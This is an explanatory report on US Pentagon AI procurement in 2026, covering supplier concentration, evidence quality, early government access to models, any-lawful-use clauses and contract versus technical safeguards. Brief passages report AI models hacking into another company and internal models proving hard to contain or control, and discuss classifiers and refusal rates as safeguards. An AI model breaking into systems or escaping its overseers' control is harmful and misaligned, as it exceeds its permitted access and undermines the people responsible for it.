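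Such choices help explain why two findings seem to conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* stated in 2025 that five companies control the foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products rely. A year later, Akimitsu found a dozen suppliers on OpenRouter, the largest with only a 19% share. The first claim is based on how few companies can afford to train such models, while the OpenRouter figures show which models a particular group of customers chose. Neither is good evidence of what the Pentagon buys. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, for example, whereas the Pentagon wants its AI from what it calls the "American technology stack".

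The time an agency needs to replace a supplier is more direct evidence of dependence than a concentration score, even an accurate one. Akimitsu cites economists who warn against inferring market power directly from concentration, since a firm may have a large share because it is better or cheaper.

### From one classified supplier to eight

Before the agreements of 2026, Claude was the only AI tool that the Pentagon permitted in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the eight companies that signed up in May 2026 eventually supply equal amounts, the score will fall to 1,250. If one company supplies 60% and the other seven split the rest equally, the score will be about 3,830, so supplier concentration would fall substantially in either case.

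However, the index doesn't measure the buyer's power over suppliers. The Pentagon is the only customer for its own classified networks, and its power grows as the number of suppliers increases. If its only supplier refuses, the work stops until the Pentagon has found and approved a replacement, but if eight suppliers can do the same job, officials can give the work to another company the same week.

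If each supplier independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use, a sole supplier would block that use half the time. Eight suppliers would block it only if they all refused, which would happen once in 256 cases, or about 0.4% of the time.

Real companies influence one another, and a public scandal or staff protest could lead several to refuse at once. But the Pentagon also chooses its suppliers, and its insistence on an any-lawful-use clause tends to exclude the companies most likely to refuse later. The chance that all the remaining companies refuse may therefore be even smaller than calculated.

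Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described this effect to Anthropic at a meeting in February 2026, saying that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. That wording comes from an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defenders such as Thayer think removing the veto returns authority to elected officials, while critics think it removes one of the few checks on them. Both sides can accept that a single supplier's refusal now matters less, but they disagree about whether other checks are good enough to replace it.

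The veto may have been weak even when there was only one supplier. Anthropic's limits were only written terms, and the court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The move to eight suppliers therefore changed what officials could do by less than the calculation implies.

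Even if a government had eight model suppliers, a refusal by one chip maker could still stop the work if all eight depended on its chips. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing for AI models. The score for models doesn't measure this dependence, so concentration in the supply of chips and other inputs needs to be measured separately.

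The clearest sign that power had become more concentrated in the executive would be a case in which one supplier refused a use of AI, another then carried it out, and no legislator or judge could stop it. The agreements make such a case easier to arrange, but they are not evidence that one has happened.

### How strong is the evidence?

Evidence about these contracts comes from sources of very different quality. From strongest to weakest, the usual order is:

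1. a signed contract
2. a court's finding
3. a sworn statement
4. an official release
5. a company's post
6. an anonymous report

The order mostly reflects how easily others can check a statement and what happens to people who get it wrong. For example, a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, which is far more than a press officer risks by exaggerating.

The best source also depends on the question. A contract is excellent evidence of what the parties promised, but it is poor evidence of what an agency does day to day, which an anonymous official may know more about.

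Courts can expose weak official claims. The Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic relied heavily on the claim that the company had backdoor access to its models after the government installed them. The government backed away from this claim in the California case, and the court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access.

Courts can also disagree. The appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for regarding the continued use of Claude as a security risk, as Bot Mutiny reported. The parties in California accepted as fact that there was no backdoor, but the size of the remaining risk is a matter of judgment, and the judges disagreed about it. A court's findings of fact are usually safer to rely on than the overall result.

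Reading the ruling itself is worthwhile because summaries contain mistakes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the dissenting judge in Washington argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not".

Even a contract can be hard to grade. The Intercept used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, to ask the Pentagon for its final AI contracts and no drafts. The Pentagon released a document, labelled P00003, that required OpenAI to work on models with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle describes what happened next:

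- A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard this.
- OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording.
- The lawyer later said that the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without giving a date.
- A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would still be true if an earlier contract had contained it.

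Another document shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003 on 6 February 2026. The update that both sides signed on 27 February has a section with the same title, but the Pentagon blacked out all of the section's text. There is therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The Intercept is also not neutral, because it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

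Sometimes a weak source provides a useful check on a stronger one. The War Department's May 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months. But the official who preferred to use Claude at home told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents." Vincent's article also has a photograph of sailors at Pearl Harbor learning to build them. Perhaps only some offices have the feature, or the release counted very simple tools as agents. Until someone finds out which, the official total is poor evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

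### Common errors

Many exaggerated claims start with a contract's ceiling. The four awards of July 2025 have ceilings totaling $800 million, but the government may have spent far less. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of documents on these awards.

Announcements can also be mistaken for working systems. OpenAI and xAI received their awards in July 2025, but more than 13 months passed before ChatGPT and Grok appeared on GenAI.mil. In spring 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both companies had also signed contracts for the classified networks, but Claude was still the only model in use there because theirs were not ready. A count of contracts at that point would have shown three suppliers, although only one had a working model on those networks. Breaking Defense noted that the May announcements did not include availability dates for the eight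 companies' products.

Usage figures can mislead in a similar way. The War Department said in May that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. Someone who logged in once may count towards that total as much as someone who relies on the site every day.

People on both sides also mistake intentions for results. The Pentagon says it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier it cannot easily replace. It may be sincere and still fail, and the test is how long it takes to switch suppliers next time. Critics make the same mistake if they take the Pentagon's wish for "minimal refusal rates" as proof that its models rarely refuse. To show that, someone with access would have to give the military and commercial versions the same requests and count the refusals.

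## What have the laboratories supplied, and who gets the strongest models?

Access to AI within the US government is very uneven, partly because the laboratories delivered their models to one network and one agency at a time.

### From Claude to eight suppliers

Anthropic's first government users worked in defence and intelligence. They started with Claude in 2024 and moved to the Claude Gov models, which they accessed through partner companies' platforms, in March 2025. The Pentagon and the General Services Administration did not clear Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work until June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

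The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes. Their stated purpose was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and they covered everything from combat to logistics. Biddle reports that these prototypes became the basis for the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

Civilian agencies could get Anthropic's Claude through the General Services Administration (GSA) from August 2025. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the GSA suspended all of the company's models that day on USAi, the GSA's AI service for federal agencies. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week. The Pentagon, which depended on Claude far more, had up to six months to stop using it.

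GenAI.mil brought a frontier model to ordinary Pentagon staff in December 2025. At the launch, the War Department (2025) promised AI on every desktop in the Pentagon and at American bases around the world, and said that Google's Gemini would check its answers against Google Search. Officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to follow soon. But when the Pentagon discussed adding Claude that autumn, it told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits, and their dispute grew out of those talks. ChatGPT and Grok were added almost nine months after the launch.

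Meanwhile, the Pentagon was looking for other models for its classified networks. News of a deal with xAI came on 23 February 2026, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (Warren, 2026). OpenAI reportedly completed a deal on 27 February, either shortly before Trump's order or hours after it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

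The 1 May announcement extended the list to eight companies but did not say which products each would supply. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She also asked whether all eight had agreed to the same terms.

Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT reached the unclassified portal that August only after months of security testing. The military version began with chat, file uploads, shared projects and customised assistants, and the Pentagon said other features would follow.

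### What the companies do besides selling software

A buyer of office software doesn't usually ask the seller to help write its strategy. The four prototype agreements do ask for this, according to the files that The Intercept obtained. They describe a continuing exchange of information and advice:

- The Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
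- The companies brief officials on how their models perform and what future ones may be able to do.
- All four companies comment on the Pentagon's strategy for frontier AI. Google also briefs it on how adversaries use AI.
- Engineers and policy experts from the companies join officials in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations.
- The companies forecast the risks of their own next models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise".

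OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026 goes further by placing company engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its system. They may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Later versions of the contracts add other services, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

There are good reasons for much of this. The laboratories know what their next models can do before anyone else does, and officials who don't understand a model will buy and use it badly. The government also cannot do without outside help. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an essay written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), describes frontier AI as a technology the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from."

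But these advisers are also sellers. If an official asks whether a planning task needs a frontier model or whether a cheaper program would do, a laboratory has an interest in the answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Biddle that the same conflict of interest affects the risk forecasts. In Khlaaf's view, the laboratories have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasised risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf would rely on independent assessments instead.

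The exchange could also strengthen the existing suppliers, because a laboratory that has seen the Pentagon's test data and plans can prepare its next model for them, while a newcomer has to guess. The files show that the parties agreed to these services, but not how many briefings took place or whether any advice changed a decision. They are therefore better evidence of the companies' access to officials than of their influence over them.

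### How much the Pentagon uses the models

The Pentagon's count of people who have used GenAI.mil rose from 1.3 million in early May 2026 to 1.5 million in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). By early July it was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

The weekly figure reported in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is more useful than these totals. It probably means well over half of the people with access used the portal that week. About half a million are "power users", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

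The average user doesn't seem to have used it much in the early months. The War Department said in May that the first 1.3 million users had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 90 million prompts would be only about 70 per user, or roughly three a week. Some people had joined only recently, which lowers the average, and use may well have grown since.

Some staff also use AI because their managers tell them to. One official told Vincent in September that nobody on the team could hand in work without running it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, but such rules mean that high usage doesn't prove people find the tools helpful.

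Hale reported that Pentagon officials boasted of using the portal to produce reports to Congress. Legislators rely on these reports to oversee the department, so an AI error could mislead them if nobody checks the drafts carefully.

Warren complained that the Pentagon's May announcement offered only how much the tools were used as evidence of success. The announcement did say the tools had cut many tasks "from months to days", but it gave no examples. A better measure of success would compare the same task with and without AI, and count both the time saved and the mistakes.

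#### Maven and Iran

Officials disagree about how good the tools are. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in September that troops on the Maven system much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He offered no test results, and he had been one of the main officials in the dispute with Anthropic. Warren had asked the Pentagon in July how it compares the accuracy of companies' models.

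At the same conference, the official who could do four hours' work in 20 minutes with Claude at home warned against overselling the Pentagon's progress. GenAI.mil had no programming interface through which other software could call the models, and it could not work inside an email inbox. Michael and this official may both be right, because Maven has AI built into the software that troops already use, while GenAI.mil was mainly a website where staff could chat with a model.

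The most serious reported use is in the war with Iran. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Biddle writes that this happened despite Hegseth's ban, but the ban let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months.

"Target identification" could mean that Claude summarised intelligence about a site that analysts had already chosen, or that it proposed the site, which would have given it much more influence on who died. The report is therefore evidence that Claude had a role in choosing targets, but not that it made the choice.

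Anthropic itself may not know how the military uses its models. According to Biddle, a US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

### Early access to Mythos

Giving two million people an ordinary chatbot does not concentrate much power, but exclusive access to a much stronger model might, even if only a few hundred people had it.

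The clearest case of such access is Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work through its Project Glasswing programme. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. NASA reportedly began to use it, as the NSA did.

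The government was therefore seeking Anthropic's newest model while treating the company as a supply chain risk. The court in California thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Officials valued early access enough to seek it even from a company that the president had told them to stop using.

In June 2026 the government effectively took two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

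The gap between ordinary and restricted access has since narrowed in one respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do research in those fields can apply for Mythos. The public therefore gets the same general ability as approved organisations, but Fable refuses some requests that Mythos accepts.

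That is a reasonable way to keep dangerous skills from criminals while letting defenders use them. It also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, and since June 2026 the government has had a formal role in that decision.

### How the government sees models first

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, which gave government testers access to major new models before and after release.

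An executive order of 2 June then described a more formal process, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works roughly like this:

1. A company asks whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of what the model can do in cybersecurity.
2. If it is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days.
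3. The company then releases it to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government.
4. The company decides when to offer the model to the public.

News reports, including Forlini's, described the 30 days as a period before public release. The order instead counts them back from the release to trusted partners, and it doesn't specify how long those partners have the model before the public does. The government could therefore have a model much more than a month before the public.

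Helping to choose the partners gives officials significant power. A bank or software company that gets a model early can find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before criminals can use the same tool, while a rival without early access has to wait. The order's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, but officials could also favour companies they like, and outsiders would find this hard to detect without knowing the criteria.

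The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. But a company may find it hard to decline. Anthropic had two models taken off the market in June, and any company that wants to avoid the same treatment has good reason to cooperate.

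Testing a model shows the government what it can do, but an intelligence agency that is allowed to use the model can carry out its own operations with it. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but leaves the details to a framework that agencies were to design with the companies.

#### The unpublished framework

The White House reviewed that framework on 4 August 2026 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that those at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the White House did not publish it.

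The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

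Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the framework's secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that members of Congress criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

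The case for keeping the framework secret applies only to its cybersecurity tests. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn what the government considers dangerous. The White House could still publish how long officials keep a model, whether they may use it in operations, and how they choose the trusted partners, because none of that would help an attacker.

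The secrecy makes both kinds of concentration harder to judge. Large companies that have seen the rules can prepare for them, an advantage smaller companies lack. The public doesn't know whether the NSA may use a new model or only test it. The order names only executive branch officials and does not give Congress or the courts the same early access.

#### Who else may test the models

Independent testers could give the public some of what officials know, but the White House has also become more involved in the testing. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

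In September 2026 the White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until US officials had reviewed them. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives this explanation: "Because they're American companies".

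The request did not end British access. The UK AI Security Institute described its test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The White House seems to have wanted to get access first rather than to shut the British out. Even so, a foreign government's testers are among the few outsiders who can check what American officials and companies say about a new model, and a delay makes that check less useful.

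### Models and discoveries that stay inside the companies

The laboratories' own staff may have the strongest models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

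This is good evidence of a gap between the laboratories and everybody else, but it doesn't show that officials have these models too. If Nguyen is right that the government cannot build an equivalent by itself, its access depends on what the companies choose to share or can be pressured into sharing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Doing so would also leave the model's owner with a capability that neither the public nor most of the government could match.

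Sometimes the companies share what a model has found without sharing the model. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public, and they have not named the algorithms or described their methods.

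The government was already acting by then. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), the US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

Telling a government first is easy to defend. If the companies had published the weaknesses at once, criminals could have attacked banks and hospitals before anyone had time to protect them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are already public, so other organisations can protect themselves by switching to them without knowing the details.

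The NSA's two jobs, protecting American systems and intercepting foreign communications, can conflict. It could exploit abroad the same weaknesses it must fix at home, for as long as other countries keep the old encryption. There is no evidence that it has done so with these discoveries. But many people outside the United States rely on the same cryptography, and they have to trust that an agency with a reason to exploit the weaknesses will help remove them.

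In this case the government's advantage came from what it knew, and it may not have had either model. Counting the models that agencies can use would miss this advantage, which is better measured by how long officials know about a discovery before everyone else can protect themselves against it.

### Where the public is better served

Most officials do not have better models than the public. President Trump acknowledged this in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their staff can use. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing procedures. Meeting that deadline would not by itself have given staff better tools.

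Much of the delay comes from testing. A company replaces a Claude model with a newly trained one instead of updating it like ordinary software, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. Consumers can often use a new model on release day. If laboratories release models every few months and approval also takes months, officials may always be about one generation behind.

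The Pentagon has also banned Anthropic, a leading supplier. The official who praised Claude pays for it personally and can use it only at home. Whether or not the ban is justified, it prevents staff from using a tool at work that at least some of them prefer.

Security officers have good reason to make military staff wait for some of the missing features. An agent that can read an inbox and run other software is much more useful than a chatbot, but also much more dangerous if it goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents of its own.

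The memorandum's remedy could therefore lead to less testing, because it calls for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models, and the quickest way to onboard a model is to test it less. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, so agencies will sometimes have to choose between speed and rigor.

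## What do the contracts allow, and who can enforce their limits?

Hegseth was pushing for speed months before President Trump's memorandum. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also changed what the military may do with the models by ordering officials to write "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026.

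### The any-lawful-use clause

An any-lawful-use clause removes the supplier's own rules, so only the law limits use of the model. Defense One (2026), a military news site, explained that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. Hegseth justified the clause by saying that the Pentagon needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

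The clause doesn't make illegal acts legal. An officer who may not bomb a hospital may not use AI to do it. But the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may rule much later or never. A supplier that reads the law differently could claim breach of contract, but only if it knew about the disputed use.

There is a practical case for the clause. Without it, a commander whose system combines models from three companies would have to follow three sets of rules, written in terms that no court has interpreted. The commander might also have to call a company for an exception during a battle, which few would want to do. Emil Michael said in a declaration in the California case that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The U.S. District Court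 for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the limits themselves.

The case against allowing any lawful use is that a particular model may be unsuited to a use that is lawful. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also warned that if the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance, the model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Both claims are about a product, which its maker probably understands better than a government lawyer does. Hegseth's strategy accepts more of this risk, on the grounds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which means that a model does not fully follow the intentions of the people who train or use it.

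### Promises, safeguards and laws

A limit on the use of a model can be a promise in a contract, a safeguard the company builds and runs, or a law.

The contract's limits work only if the government follows them or the company discovers a violation, in which case the company can end the contract. A person whom the government has wrongly watched is not a party to the contract, so they normally can't enforce it.

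A safeguard is a technical measure. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, or it can run a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and may block them. A safeguard can work when nobody at the company is watching, but it fails if the buyer gets a version without it or if the software doesn't recognise a forbidden task.

A law binds an agency whichever model it uses, so the agency can't avoid it by changing suppliers. But Congress has to pass it, and somebody still has to detect violations. A Pentagon directive can look like a law but is much weaker, because the department that has to obey it can also rewrite it.

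When a laboratory announces that nobody will use its model for some purpose, it may mean any of these kinds of limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ less in their stated aims than in the kind of limit each company relies on.

### Anthropic's two limits

Before the talks failed, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its usage limits. It kept only the two that had always applied to its Pentagon work, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

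The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called both limits "purely contractual", since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or block any use of it. Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training.

Anthropic could also hear about a use from someone else. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask questions. An Anthropic executive once raised questions with a software vendor about how the military had used Anthropic's technology in an operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for distrusting the company.

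The Pentagon fought hard over a promise it could have broken unnoticed. One likely reason is that written promises can constrain a large organisation from within. A military lawyer can cite them to stop a project, and a leak showing that they were broken can cause a scandal. The dispute is therefore some evidence that the Pentagon expected to follow the terms it signed.

### OpenAI's three red lines

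OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause and added conditions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the day after the deal, lists three red lines and quotes the parts of the contract meant to protect them, but the red lines are broader than the contract.

| Public red line | What the quoted contract terms forbid |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March 2026, also deliberate tracking of Americans, including with bought data |
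| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over such decisions where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human to approve them |

The terms on weapons and on high-stakes decisions forbid only what other rules already forbid. They still have some value, because they let OpenAI end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its own rules. But unlike Anthropic's limits, they don't hold the Pentagon to a higher standard than those rules.

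OpenAI maintains that its models must meet today's standards on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the government later loosens them, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The quoted text supports this best for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites with its date, 25 January 2023, as the source of a testing requirement. The wording on human control refers, without a date, to whatever "Department policy requires", which a government lawyer could argue means the policy in force at any given time. The rest of the contract may settle the point, but OpenAI has not published it.

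#### The technical safeguards

OpenAI relies more on its other protections:

- **Cloud only.** The models run in data centres. OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone.
- **Safety software.** OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around its models and can update the classifiers.
- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

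OpenAI argues that this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see far more of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic could. OpenAI also criticised other laboratories for loosening the safeguards on their national security models and relying on usage policies instead, a description that fits Claude Gov.

Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published and the government later cited in court. OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work his own company was losing, but he also knew from experience how little a supplier may see on a classified network.

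Outsiders can't tell who is right. Biddle reported that OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of the section's text before releasing the agreement. The section might describe OpenAI's monitoring of the Pentagon, the Pentagon's monitoring of the system, or both. The agreement also places engineers inside the military. They may notice misuse, but reporting it would be awkward because they work alongside the people they would have to report, and secrecy rules restrict what they can tell colleagues without clearances.

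#### A conflict with the June memorandum

Trump's June 2026 memorandum may have made OpenAI's safeguards harder to keep. The White House directed national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

The policy's wording leaves unclear whether government approval can excuse every action it restricts or only modifications. If approval can excuse all of them, OpenAI may keep the classifiers that officials have accepted, although it might need permission to make them stricter. If approval can excuse only modifications, a classifier that blocks the Pentagon's requests seems to conflict with the policy even if officials have accepted it, because blocking a request prevents a use.

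The conflict matters because agencies must, under the memorandum and as far as the law permits, end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. OpenAI may therefore have a contract that gives it control of its safety software, while the agency it supplies has orders not to let a supplier block the agency's work.

### The file on "minimal refusal rates"

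A model's own refusals are the safeguard most likely to remain on a network that its maker can't see, because they come with the model. The disputed OpenAI document matters because, among other work for the Pentagon, it would require OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the Pentagon call the document a draft, but the government's lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version before saying it was not. Biddle adds that none of the released documents is marked as a draft, and that a Pentagon official promised to explain the mix-up but then stopped answering questions.

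Even as a draft, the document shows what the buyer wanted. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It may also have a more innocent meaning, because a military planner can't use a model that refuses ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes. A model could accept nearly all ordinary military work and still refuse to build a file on every resident of Ohio.

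OpenAI has said that it doesn't supply the Pentagon with models that have "guardrails off" or no safety training. That statement doesn't rule out supplying a model that refuses much less than the public one.

Khlaaf also worries that private companies now make decisions about warfare that are ultimately a state's responsibility, including which safeguards should limit a military. A critic of the Pentagon's contracts can therefore agree with Hegseth that a company shouldn't set the rules of war and still think the present rules are inadequate.

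### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

The public knows much less about the other companies' terms. The Pentagon has disclosed that its May 2026 agreements with eight companies, including Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no further details about the contracts.

The documents that The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI have no section on oversight, unlike OpenAI's. But they concern the earlier prototype agreements. A fair comparison with OpenAI's classified contract would require the government to release the equivalent contracts for Google and xAI, which may include safeguards that outsiders haven't seen.

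OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory. Warren wanted to know whether the Pentagon had given any of the eight companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic in February. If it had, its objection to Anthropic would look more like a dispute with one company than a principle about who controls the military.

### An example: profiling Americans with bought location data

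Suppose a Pentagon office buys six months of phone location records for an American city from data brokers, who gather them from ordinary apps. The office asks a model to work out where each phone is at night, match those addresses to names, and list every resident who often visits any of 20 buildings that officials associate with a foreign government.

The example is invented, but Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and asked whether it buys location data and analyses it with AI. Without AI, a team of analysts might need months to turn the raw records into a list of names.

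#### Which law applies?

No law clearly forbids the profile. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in Carpenter v. United States that under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The government had demanded the records in that case, which did not involve records that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think it needed a warrant to use bought data. In February 2026 Amodei also said that buying records of Americans' movements without a warrant is legal under current law, though he meant this as a criticism.

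OpenAI's contract also cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but that law mainly covers intercepting communications and compelling companies to hand over records, not buying data. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's related directives are more relevant. According to the contract, the directives require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The office has such a purpose here, even if nearly everyone in the data is an ordinary resident, because it is looking for people with ties to a foreign government.

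The June memorandum adds little. It forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it does not stop surveillance that officials have authorised and consider lawful. It also gives nobody a right to sue. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service".

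#### What does each contract permit?

If a supplier has agreed to any lawful use with no other conditions, the office may go ahead once its lawyers approve.

Anthropic's limit probably forbids the profile, because the model would examine a whole city to find a few people. Officials could reply that a final list of 200 names isn't "mass" surveillance. The model might refuse. If it didn't, Anthropic would learn of the project only if someone told the company.

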